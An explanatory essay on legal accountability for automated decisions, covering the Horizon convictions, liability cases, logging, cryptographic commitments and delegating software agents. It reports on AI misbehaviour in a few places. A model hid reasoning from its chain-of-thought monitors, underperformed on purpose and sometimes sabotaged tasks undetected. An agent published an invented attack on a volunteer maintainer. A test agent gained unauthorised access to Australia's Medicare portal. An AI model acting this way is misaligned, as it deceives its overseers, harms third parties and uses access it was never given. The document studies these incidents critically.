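In 2019, in a joint case brought by 555 sub-postmasters, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. Much of the proof came from Fujitsu's own lists of known errors. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the sub-postmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Few individuals could have paid to bring such a case alone. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's faults.

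At that pace the remaining appeals would have taken many years, so in May 2024 Parliament overturned around 900 convictions by statute. The statute set conditions, such as the date and type of the offence, but did not require proof of what Horizon had done in a particular branch. It presumably cleared some people who had stolen. Parliament accepted this because so many of the others were innocent and could no longer prove it.

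The statute covers only Horizon. An earlier accounting program, Capture, ran on floppy disks in individual branches, and convictions based on it must go through the ordinary appeal courts. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that in 2026 the Post Office was contesting all three appeals over pre-Horizon software that had reached the Court of Appeal, and that about 30 more cases were under review. In January, its chairman told members of parliament that legislation should overturn such convictions. He later said that the Post Office, as the original prosecutor, must follow the courts' rules until the government introduces a law.

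The presumption has been harder to change. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about it in January 2025, and in September 2026 its page still listed the call for evidence only as closed. Baroness Chakrabarti tried to change the law in the House of Lords. Her first amendment, set out in UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*, would have restored section 69. The ministry had already warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could delay many trials, since fraud cases alone can involve thousands of digital documents.

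Her revised amendment largely met this objection. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), it would have abolished the presumption but still let courts admit computer evidence in three situations:

- nobody challenged it;
- nobody could reasonably challenge it;
- the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

An undisputed text message would not have needed an expert, but a disputed Horizon balance would have needed some proof. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters for over a decade, added that France, Germany and India require more proof than England does and that their criminal courts still function.

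Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, after the minister indicated she would rather change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run. Lord Arbuthnot objected that this would leave the presumption in place and asked what would happen in civil cases, according to Parallel Parliament. Another peer asked how anyone could point to a glitch without access to the system, Westminster Brief reports.

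New rules could give defendants that access, but they probably cannot abolish the presumption, because it is part of the common law. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) record its view in June that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law decides that.

Restoring section 69 would not be enough for newer systems. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated. A fraud model can operate as its makers intended and still be wrong about Ms Adler, so a court would learn very little from proof that it was "operating properly". The court would need to know how often the model is wrong about people like her.

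### Holding someone responsible without a technical explanation

A court sometimes doesn't need to know why software went wrong. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after the journey. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, in effect treating the program as a separate legal entity.

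In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had given no information about how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal could decide the case without it.

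This principle would give Ms Adler one organisation that has to answer her. However, Moffatt could show that the answer was wrong by comparing a screenshot of it with the correct rule elsewhere on the same website. A claimant still has to show that there was a mistake even when it is hidden inside a calculation.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable, which means that an injured person doesn't have to prove fault. She must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but if she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

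- The manufacturer does not disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. A company's silence about known errors helped the prosecution in the Horizon cases, but under the directive it would help the claimant.

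None of this would help Ms Adler. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but excludes purely financial losses and discrimination. It also applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to change their own laws.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including discrimination by recruitment software. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People physically injured by software therefore have the best remedy,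 while people denied a job or a benefit by software must mostly rely on national law.

### Suing the supplier: *Mobley v. Workday*

An American court is considering whether rejected job applicants can sue the company that supplied the screening software. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's tools turned him down more than 100 times because of his race, age and disability. He couldn't see how the tools worked, but one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Judge Rita Lin let the case continue partly because of such details.

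American discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she accepted that Workday could be an agent, since its customers had plausibly delegated advancing and rejecting applicants to it. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) quotes her reasoning that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else.

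A weakness of the theory is that an agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but an employer may have little control over how purchased software scores an applicant. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that Judge Lin's reasoning already contains the answer, which Chang calls "Functional Control Inversion". In early March 2026, Workday asked for permission to appeal.

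In her latest substantive ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Lin let claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law proceed. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she held that under this law a company answers directly for what it does on an employer's behalf. The applicants therefore don't have to win against each employer first. People outside California can also rely on the law, because they allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Judge Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and struck out a theory about Workday's own hiring, because she had not given permission to add them.

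None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate. The applicants rely mainly on disparate impact, which means that they need to show a significantly worse outcome for a protected group but not an intention to discriminate, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains. A court can establish this without opening the software. Suppose that a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. If both groups really had the same chance, the gap would be

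(0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × 2/1,000) ≈ 5.2 standard errors,

which would happen by luck less than once in a million times. The employer could still defend the tool by showing that it selects for something the job requires.

But this method needs many applicants. If the same 2,000 people had applied to 200 employers, each employer would have considered about five men and five women, too few for its figures to prove anything. The applicants in the Workday case have therefore asked the court to let them sue as a class. They argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so one answer would settle the question for everyone.

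Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026. It also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions. It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. According to Hoff's *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026), Workday argues that the applicants cannot show that the tools affected them all in the same way.

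This objection is serious, since women might do worse in the combined figures only because they applied for more competitive jobs, even if every employer treated the sexes alike. But Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group, and applicants can hardly prove from a rejection email that it did. Workday and its customers hold the records of which feature ran on which application. If claims fail because records are missing, suppliers will have good reason not to keep them.

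A lawsuit may also end without revealing how the decision was made. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent cases which show that an employer can win without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

### Orders that change the system

Damages pay for past harm, but they don't oblige anyone to change the software. Regulators, however, can order an organisation to suspend a system, withdraw it from the market or delete the model.

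In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The chain had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the regulator, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. One of those they searched was an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

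The regulator could object that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions without having to explain why the software had mistaken any particular customer for somebody else. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The chain also had to delete the images it had collected, along with any models or algorithms developed from them, and tell others who had received the images to do the same.

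The order removed a database that could have led to more false accusations, and showed other shops that they might lose a system they had not tested. But it came more than three years after Rite Aid stopped using the technology, and it included no payment for the people staff had wrongly accused.

Deleting a model can also destroy evidence, since Ms Brandt would need the fraud model to rerun old claims. Before a model is deleted, the regulator should require a sealed copy that only investigators can use. Suspending a system works only if the office has another way to process claims, because claimants still need their money while the system is off.

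The AI Act allows national authorities to order the withdrawal or recall of AI systems that endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model that might draft the office's letters. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from providers and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

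An official with such powers can inspect a model without waiting for a claimant to make a plausible case. But the Commission is unlikely to open an investigation because one office's letters don't mention the right to appeal. That error may come from the office's own template, which the Commission's powers over models do not cover.

### Does liability deter too much or too little?

Companies often object that liability discourages useful systems. Suppose a diagnostic program finds 100 tumours a year that doctors would have missed, but injures five patients by prompting unnecessary operations. If the manufacturer must compensate those five but cannot charge for the full benefit to the other patients, it may withdraw a product that makes people better off overall.

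Something like this happened around 1990, when suppliers of plastics and other raw materials stopped selling to American makers of medical implants after patients sued the suppliers over devices that other companies had designed. Congress responded in 1998 by protecting most suppliers of raw materials, while implant makers remained liable. Lawmakers could treat AI similarly by concentrating liability on the companies that control a system's design and use. The European directive also limits the danger by making companies liable only when a product is defective. A program that misses some tumours isn't defective if it is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

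For systems like the one in Ms Adler's office, liability is more likely to deter too little than too much. If the 150 wrongly refused claimants each lose 3,000, the total harm is 450,000. Suppose testing the specification properly would have cost 50,000. If only 4 per cent of the claimants obtain compensation, the office pays 18,000 and saves money by not testing. If half of them do, it pays 225,000, and testing would have been cheaper. Disclosure duties and presumptions help by bringing what the office pays closer to the harm it causes.

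Another objection is that firms will insure themselves and carry on. But victims are more likely to receive their money from an insurer than from a bankrupt software company. Insurance can also encourage care if the premium depends on the risk. An insurer that expected to pay 225,000 a year could offer the office a discount of 100,000 for testing its system, and the office would gain 50,000 by accepting.

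But the insurer can offer this discount only if it can tell a good test from a bad one. If the provider also keeps the model secret from the insurer, careful and careless offices will pay about the same premium. Neither will save money by finding the duplicate wage reports, so a regulator would have to order the test.

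## What records make a decision traceable?

A tribunal, a regulator and an insurer would all need to know what happened on the day the benefits office refused Ms Adler. Software can record this automatically, but somebody has to choose in advance what it should record.

### One refusal on record

The office kept no complete record of her refusal. If it had, the record might have looked like this:

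| Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Housing benefit claim 20417, Adler. Refused 28 January, 10:37 | Which decision is this? |
| Declared income: 1,200. Wage reports on file: October 1,200; November 1,200; November (refiled) 1,200; December 1,200 | What information did the system have that day? |
| Rule specification 3.2: add all reports, divide by three. Result: 1,600 | Which rule did it apply, and with what result? |
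| Author: the company's analyst. Approval: the office's head of benefits, 20 November | Who settled the rule, and who accepted it? |
| Fraud model 1.4. Approval: head of benefits, 2 December. Score: 74 | Which version scored the claim, and who let it into use? |
| Threshold: 70. Chosen by: office manager, 9 December. Reason: keeps refusals below 10 per cent | Who drew the line, and why there? |
| Official 12 opened the claim at 10:32 and confirmed at 10:37. Screen: score only, no wage reports | What did the person do, and what could he see? |
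| Standard letter 6, 29 January. Result also sent to the council's heating discount system | What did the office tell her, and who else relied on the decision? |

The tribunal could find the mistake in the second and third rows within a minute, and Ms Brandt could search the same rows of every other record for refiled wages. But this works only if the record contains a copy of the wage reports and not just a link to the tax authority's database. (If a software agent had handled the claim, the record would also need to identify whom it acted for and what it delegated.)

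Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, since daily practice often differs from the written procedure. The office's manual may require officials to check every refusal against the wage reports, but the row about official 12 would show that he couldn't have done so.

They call a decision process "reviewable" if its records let others assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole. They want an organisation to document four stages, and most of the rows above belong to only one of them.

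| Stage | What to record | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, its expected risks, the contract with the supplier | Why the office wanted a fraud score, and whether it can make the company disclose the model |
| Model building | Where the data came from, how developers prepared them, which alternatives they rejected, test results | Which old fraud cases the company used |
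| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, versions, human steps, consequences | The refusal of 28 January |
| Investigation | Audits, their findings, what the organisation disclosed and to whom | What Ms Brandt found in June, and what the office did about it |

The idea comes from English administrative law, under which officials have no general duty to give reasons. Judges mostly ask whether the process was correct. For example, an official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, must not rely on false information, and may take advice but not hand the whole decision to someone else. A court can check much of this without understanding the fraud model. It would see from the inputs that the office had counted the same wages twice, and from the five minutes the official spent on the case that he may have left the decision to the software.

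But recording everything would be a mistake. If the office sent the tribunal a million lines of system logs, the four wage reports would be as hard to find as before. The records would also contain every claimant's income, which other authorities might want to see. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records that are relevant to the likely forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, and a record of who has opened them. They offer this as a framework and leave later research to establish what each kind of system should log.

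### Proving that the office applied its rule

Somebody could alter even a complete record afterwards, and the office may have good reason to keep parts of it secret, such as the signs of fraud that the office looks for. Publishing the program would not settle whether the record had been altered, because Ms Adler could still wonder whether the office had used the published version in her case.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose to solve both with cryptography. In the benefits office, their method would work like this:

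1. Before it decides any claims, the office finalises its program and calculates a "commitment" from it, a short string of characters that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the program from the string, and the office cannot later produce a different program that fits it. The office publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date, such as an official gazette.
2. When it decides a claim, it calculates and publishes two more commitments, one to the claimant's data and one to the result.
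3. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can check this proof, but all they learn from it is that a certain statement is true. Here the statement is that the program in the first envelope, applied to the data in the second, gives the result in the third.
4. If Ms Adler goes to court, the judge can order the office to open the envelopes and can check that the contents match the published strings.

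In symbols, let P be the program, x the data and y the result. The office publishes

A = Com(P, r₁), B = Com(x, r₂), C = Com(y, r₃),

and proves that it knows contents for the three envelopes such that P(x) = y. Each r is a secret random number that serves as the key to one envelope. Without it, the third envelope would be easy to see through. The result can only be "approved" or "refused", so anyone could calculate the string for both words and see which one matched.

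This establishes that the office fixed its rule before it knew who would apply and used the same rule for everyone, which Kroll and colleagues call "procedural regularity". The office can also prove some properties of a secret rule, for instance that the result would have been the same if the applicant's sex had been different.

The method cannot force the office to keep its keys. If the office loses or destroys one, the court will know that something is wrong but not what. The court could then assume that the missing contents were unfavorable to the office, as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes a similar scheme that stores the evidence on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so that nobody can back-date an entry.

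Kroll and colleagues apply their method to the US lottery that grants up to 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect the government of choosing the winners. In the lottery for 2012, the government first announced wrong results because of programming errors and lax management. The program takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again produces different winners. Even an inspector with the complete code could not check a past draw, and an official could secretly repeat the draw until he liked the result.

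The remedy is to calculate all the random numbers from a single starting number, called the seed. The State Department would commit to one part of the seed before anyone applied, and a public draw or the applicants themselves would supply the rest. Neither side could then steer the result, and an inspector with the seed could repeat the draw exactly. It would still be hard to prove that nobody had slipped invented applicants into the list.

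### The right rule and the same rule

The proof would be valid in Ms Adler's case, because the program added four reports, divided by three and got 1,600, as the office had committed itself to doing in November. It would show that the office made the same mistake with everyone. Australia's Department of Human Services could likewise have proved that it averaged incomes consistently. Kroll and colleagues state that such a proof does not establish that the rule is lawful or good policy.

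Kim (2017) similarly objects in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory results, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. If a fraud model was trained on the cases of investigators who looked for fraud mainly among immigrants, a proof that the office applied the model consistently would not reveal this. Kroll and colleagues partly agree. Nobody directly writes the rule in a machine-learning system, so policymakers must specify which properties it should have before anyone can prove that it has them.

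The proof also cannot cover the official's part, because reading a file is not a calculation. The method can be inefficient for some uses, and most benefits offices could get much of the advantage more cheaply by depositing a dated copy of every program version and threshold with the national audit office. Claimants would then have to trust the auditors but not the benefits office.

### Who answers to whom?

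A list of events does not identify the person who must answer for them. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, try to express this in diagrams of cause and effect. A structural causal model consists of variables that the model takes as given, variables that it explains, and a function for each of the latter. A simple model of the refusal would be:

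average = sum of wage reports / 3

score = g(average, declared income)

refusal, if score > 70 and the official confirms.

We find out what one cause contributed by changing it and recalculating everything that depends on it. Without the duplicate report, the average is 1,200. Whether the score then falls below 70 depends on the function g, so the office can check this only if it kept version 1.4 of the fraud model. If we instead replace the official with a colleague who also sees only scores, the refusal probably stands.

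Kacianka and colleagues then look for standard patterns of accountability in such diagrams. One pattern comes from a management scheme that assigns four roles. Several people may be responsible for carrying out a task, but exactly one is accountable for it. Others must be consulted beforehand or informed afterwards. In the benefits office, the official would be responsible, the manager accountable, the company consulted and Ms Adler informed.

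Kacianka and colleagues apply this pattern to the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018 while driving itself. The developers had disabled the emergency braking, and the safety driver did not notice the pedestrian. We cannot separate the driver's contribution from the developers' using the diagram alone. But Uber employed both, and the researchers conclude that it was unambiguously accountable, because a change at Uber would change everything below it in the diagram. They reach this conclusion largely because they drew Uber at the top. If the diagram had started with the regulator who allowed the tests, the same reasoning could have made the regulator accountable.

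The diagrams are more useful for deciding what to log. In another example, a pilot without the necessary permission flies a drone in bad weather and it crashes. Kacianka and colleagues show that to measure the pilot's effect on the crash, one needs to log only the pilot's decision, the take-off, the flight and the crash, because the weather and the permission matter only through the decision to take off. That log is enough for that question, but a court would also ask whether the pilot was allowed to fly, and would need a record of the permission. An organisation should therefore start from the questions a forum is likely to ask. Kacianka and colleagues caution that such models are highly subjective, and that they cannot yet verify whether a diagram correctly expresses a given definition of accountability.

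### Disclosure and explanations after the event

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as a way to hold systems accountable. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, and it can expose vulnerable people. An organisation can obey a disclosure rule but defeat its purpose by burying an important document under hundreds of reams of printouts. Transparency also leaves individuals to find and interpret information, though they may have neither the time nor the training. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine how people and software work together than look for the truth inside the software.

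Reviewability avoids some of these problems, because the organisation selects its records for a particular forum and doesn't expect claimants to study the model. But it doesn't give anyone the power to force a change. Newspapers had already reported Robodebt's use of income averaging, so a better log would not have made ministers stop the scheme sooner.

Another shortcut is to have the software generate an explanation afterwards. Suppose a language model drafted the letter that wrongly denied a claimant her right to appeal, and the office asks the model why. It will generate a plausible answer, but this new text may have little to do with how the model produced the letter. Explanations of simpler models have another weakness because, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, the problem often begins outside the model. An accurate account of how the fraud model weighed an income of 1,600 would not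 show that the employer had filed the same wages twice.

Some language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is closer to a record because the text exists before the result, and developers monitor it for signs of misconduct. But OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reports that such monitoring works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes went undetected during sabotage tasks.

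OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's design alarmed several safety experts because it uses "looped transformers", networks that run the same internal calculations repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

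An office should therefore not treat a model's written reasoning as proof of why the model reached a result. It can keep that text, but it also needs the instructions, input, model version and output, which it can record without relying on the model's account. Kroll and colleagues add that choosing a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision. The office should record who made that choice and why.

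### Are people any easier to trace?

Human reasons can be hidden too. Kroll and colleagues argue that an official's biases can be hard to find and root out, whereas examiners can look into the "brain" of an algorithm. The Dutch officials who gave a woman a smaller grant because she could sew had little incentive to record that reason. If asked years later, they might have forgotten it or given a more respectable one.

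An expert can run a program on the same claim a thousand times, changing one fact each time, but nobody can test an official this way, because the official would remember the claim and notice the test. Researchers can give different versions of a file to different officials, but that shows how officials decide on average, not why one of them refused Ms Adler. English administrative law developed partly to deal with decision-makers whose thinking nobody could inspect.

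A program can be easier to examine than a person if the office has saved the version it ran and the data it used. If the office hasn't, an official is easier to examine, because he can at least answer questions at the tribunal. Even when saved, the version and data explain only the calculation. Anyone could check Robodebt's arithmetic, but the Royal Commission needed officials' emails to find out why they kept using the scheme.

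### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. The EU has also postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems like the fraud model.

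For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, the Act requires logs to record at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for benefits systems, so an office might log the score and leave out what the official saw. The duties probably don't cover the program that averages wages, where the error occurred. The minimum retention period of six months is also short, since Ms Adler's appeal alone took that long and she sued for damages only afterwards. An office that deleted its logs after six months could leave her without evidence unless another law required it to keep them.

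Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of algorithms in 2020, and the British government has a standard form on which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, its supplier, its data and people's role in the decision. Departments have been slow to use it. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the British register had only 33 entries in January, almost a year after the government made the form mandatory for departments.

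A register entry, like Canada's impact assessment of its visa software, describes a system rather than what happened to one applicant. Ms Adler's adviser could still learn from it that a fraud model exists and which company supplies it. If the entry also listed each version and threshold with its dates, the adviser would know which records to request for 28 January.

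## What changes when software agents act and delegate?

A record of Ms Adler's refusal can have eight fixed rows because every claim passes through the same steps. A software agent, by contrast, is given a goal and some tools, such as a browser or an email account, by its user, and a language model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. The same request can therefore lead to different actions on different days.

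An agent may also pass parts of its task to other agents, including some that belong to other companies. Its output is often an action rather than advice. The score of 74 had no effect on Ms Adler until the official confirmed the refusal. But an agent that can send letters or change records may do so before anyone checks its work, and a reviewer can then only try to repair the damage.

### From a question to a wrong order

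Suppose Ms Brandt wants to know why Ms Adler's file contained four wage reports. She asks the office's agent, which passes the task to a records agent that another company runs, which in turn contacts the employer's payroll system:

Ms Brandt → office's agent → records agent → payroll system

| Handover | Instruction | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Brandt to the office's agent | Find out whether the employer filed November twice | Nothing yet. She has allowed the agent to read wage reports but not to change them |
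| Office's agent to the records agent | Resolve the duplicate report for November | Purpose, because a question has become an order to fix something. Permission, because the agent uses the office's general login, which also covers corrections |
| Records agent to the payroll system | Withdraw the November reports | Identity, because the payroll system registers only the records company as the sender |

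The payroll system withdraws both November reports. Ms Adler's file now holds two reports of 1,200, the program calculates an average of 800, and her declared income is wrong again. The employer's log accurately shows that the records company withdrew two reports at 14:03, but not that the request began with Ms Brandt or that she had only asked a question.

In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) separates several roles that usually coincide when one person uses one agent. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The delegator assigns a task, and the owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. For the records agent, the principal is Ms Brandt's office, the delegator is the office's agent, and the owner is the records company. Ms Brandt can withdraw her permission, but only the company can switch the agent off.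 Ferreira therefore wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who can actually shut it down.

### How much evidence do agents leave?

Real tasks branch, so a complete record would be a delegation graph showing every agent involved and what each passed to which others. Suppose each agent splits its task among three others, and each handover has a 98 per cent chance of being fully recorded. After two rounds there have been 12 handovers, and the chance that the graph is complete is 0.98¹², or about 78 per cent. After four rounds there have been 120 handovers, and the chance falls to about 9 per cent.

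However, a tribunal that wants to explain a single action needs only the path from the person who gave the original instruction to that action. With four handovers, that path is complete 92 per cent of the time. A tribunal should therefore often be able to find out who caused the withdrawal of a wage report, even in a large system. A recommendation that combines the work of all 121 agents would be much harder to explain.

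*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* compares types of system by counting how many of six kinds of evidence each one produces just by working as designed, without extra logging. The six kinds include the logic of the decision, the boundary between one result and another, and any intervention by someone with authority.

A system of fixed rules scores 0.83, a combination of rules and a statistical model 0.50, and a statistical model with a human reviewer 0.17. A group of agents that delegate to each other scores zero. If evidence that requires extra logging earns half a point, these scores rise to 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17. A human reviewer adds less evidence than a set of rules because a rule leaves an explicit threshold and a reason for passing a case on, while a reviewer may record neither.

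The ratings are the judgements of one researcher, who did not test them on running systems. They also describe a starting point, which an organisation can improve by adding logging. The zero applies only to groups of agents that delegate freely, and a single agent with a few fixed tools would probably do better. The paper seems too pessimistic in treating evidence of interventions as unrecoverable in such groups, even with added logging. Its reason is that the agents' authority has no defined limits, but an organisation can define those limits before the agents start work.

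More worryingly, a complete record can preserve a mistake. The paper describes how one wrong input can pass through every later stage while each stage logs its own work correctly. The next agent to open Ms Adler's file would find two wage reports and record that it had found two, so nothing in its log would look wrong.

### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, using an account named MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to matplotlib's code. According to Willison (2026), the change was a minor speed improvement for a task labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib accepts new code only if a person who understands it vouches for it.

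The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened, presented invented details as facts and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. He could not find out who was running the agent. OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, so no company could switch the agent off, and he could only ask its operator publicly to contact him.

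With another programmer's help, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public data. The agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours in. During the remaining 51 hours it also published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Nguyen and colleagues, who used the case to show how an agent can be the only visible actor, write that nobody could identify the operator for over a week. In an account that Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

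The agent's instruction file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some lines were added. Otherwise, the operator sent it short messages such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported criticism of the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator did not explain why they left it running for six days.

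Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person pretending to be an AI wrote it. His only activity logs are from GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and he acknowledges that the operator may have invented the whole account.

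The operator owes an explanation whether or not they ordered the attack. If they didn't order it, they still have to justify letting a program publish about real people, telling it to respond as it likes and not reading the results.

The news site Ars Technica covered the attack and published quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It retracted the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh thinks accountability worked properly here, because readers knew whom to blame and could press the site to do better. He had no such way to influence MJ Rathbun, and could limit the damage only because he had the time and expertise to write a rebuttal the same day.

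He later asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it became inactive on GitHub. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve the evidence.

### Twelve weeks to a notification

In June 2026, during tests of an unreleased model, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

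The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and said the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access when it reviewed its agents' earlier activity after they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and messages. They are in Australian time, so the access is dated 19 June, though it was still 18 June in the United States.

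| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
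| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 23 November | The government releases almost 100 pages of correspondence | 157 |

For up to 54 days, neither OpenAI nor the government knew what had happened. At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the access might never have been discovered without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. The prime minister had already asked why the government's systems had not detected it.

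OpenAI knew for at least another 29 days and did not tell the government. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff had treated the incident as a technical matter and looked for technical staff to contact. Neither reason has much to do with how the model works, and OpenAI could have reported the access even if it could not explain why the agent had done it.

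The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The email arrived in a general inbox at 2.42 am, and the agency's staff first had to check whether the claim was true. They rated the impact as low. On the ninth day, one of the responsible minister's staff suggested informing the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Information Age also reports that an official planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. The prime minister was right to criticise the company's delay, but his government was also trying to control when the public learned of the incident.

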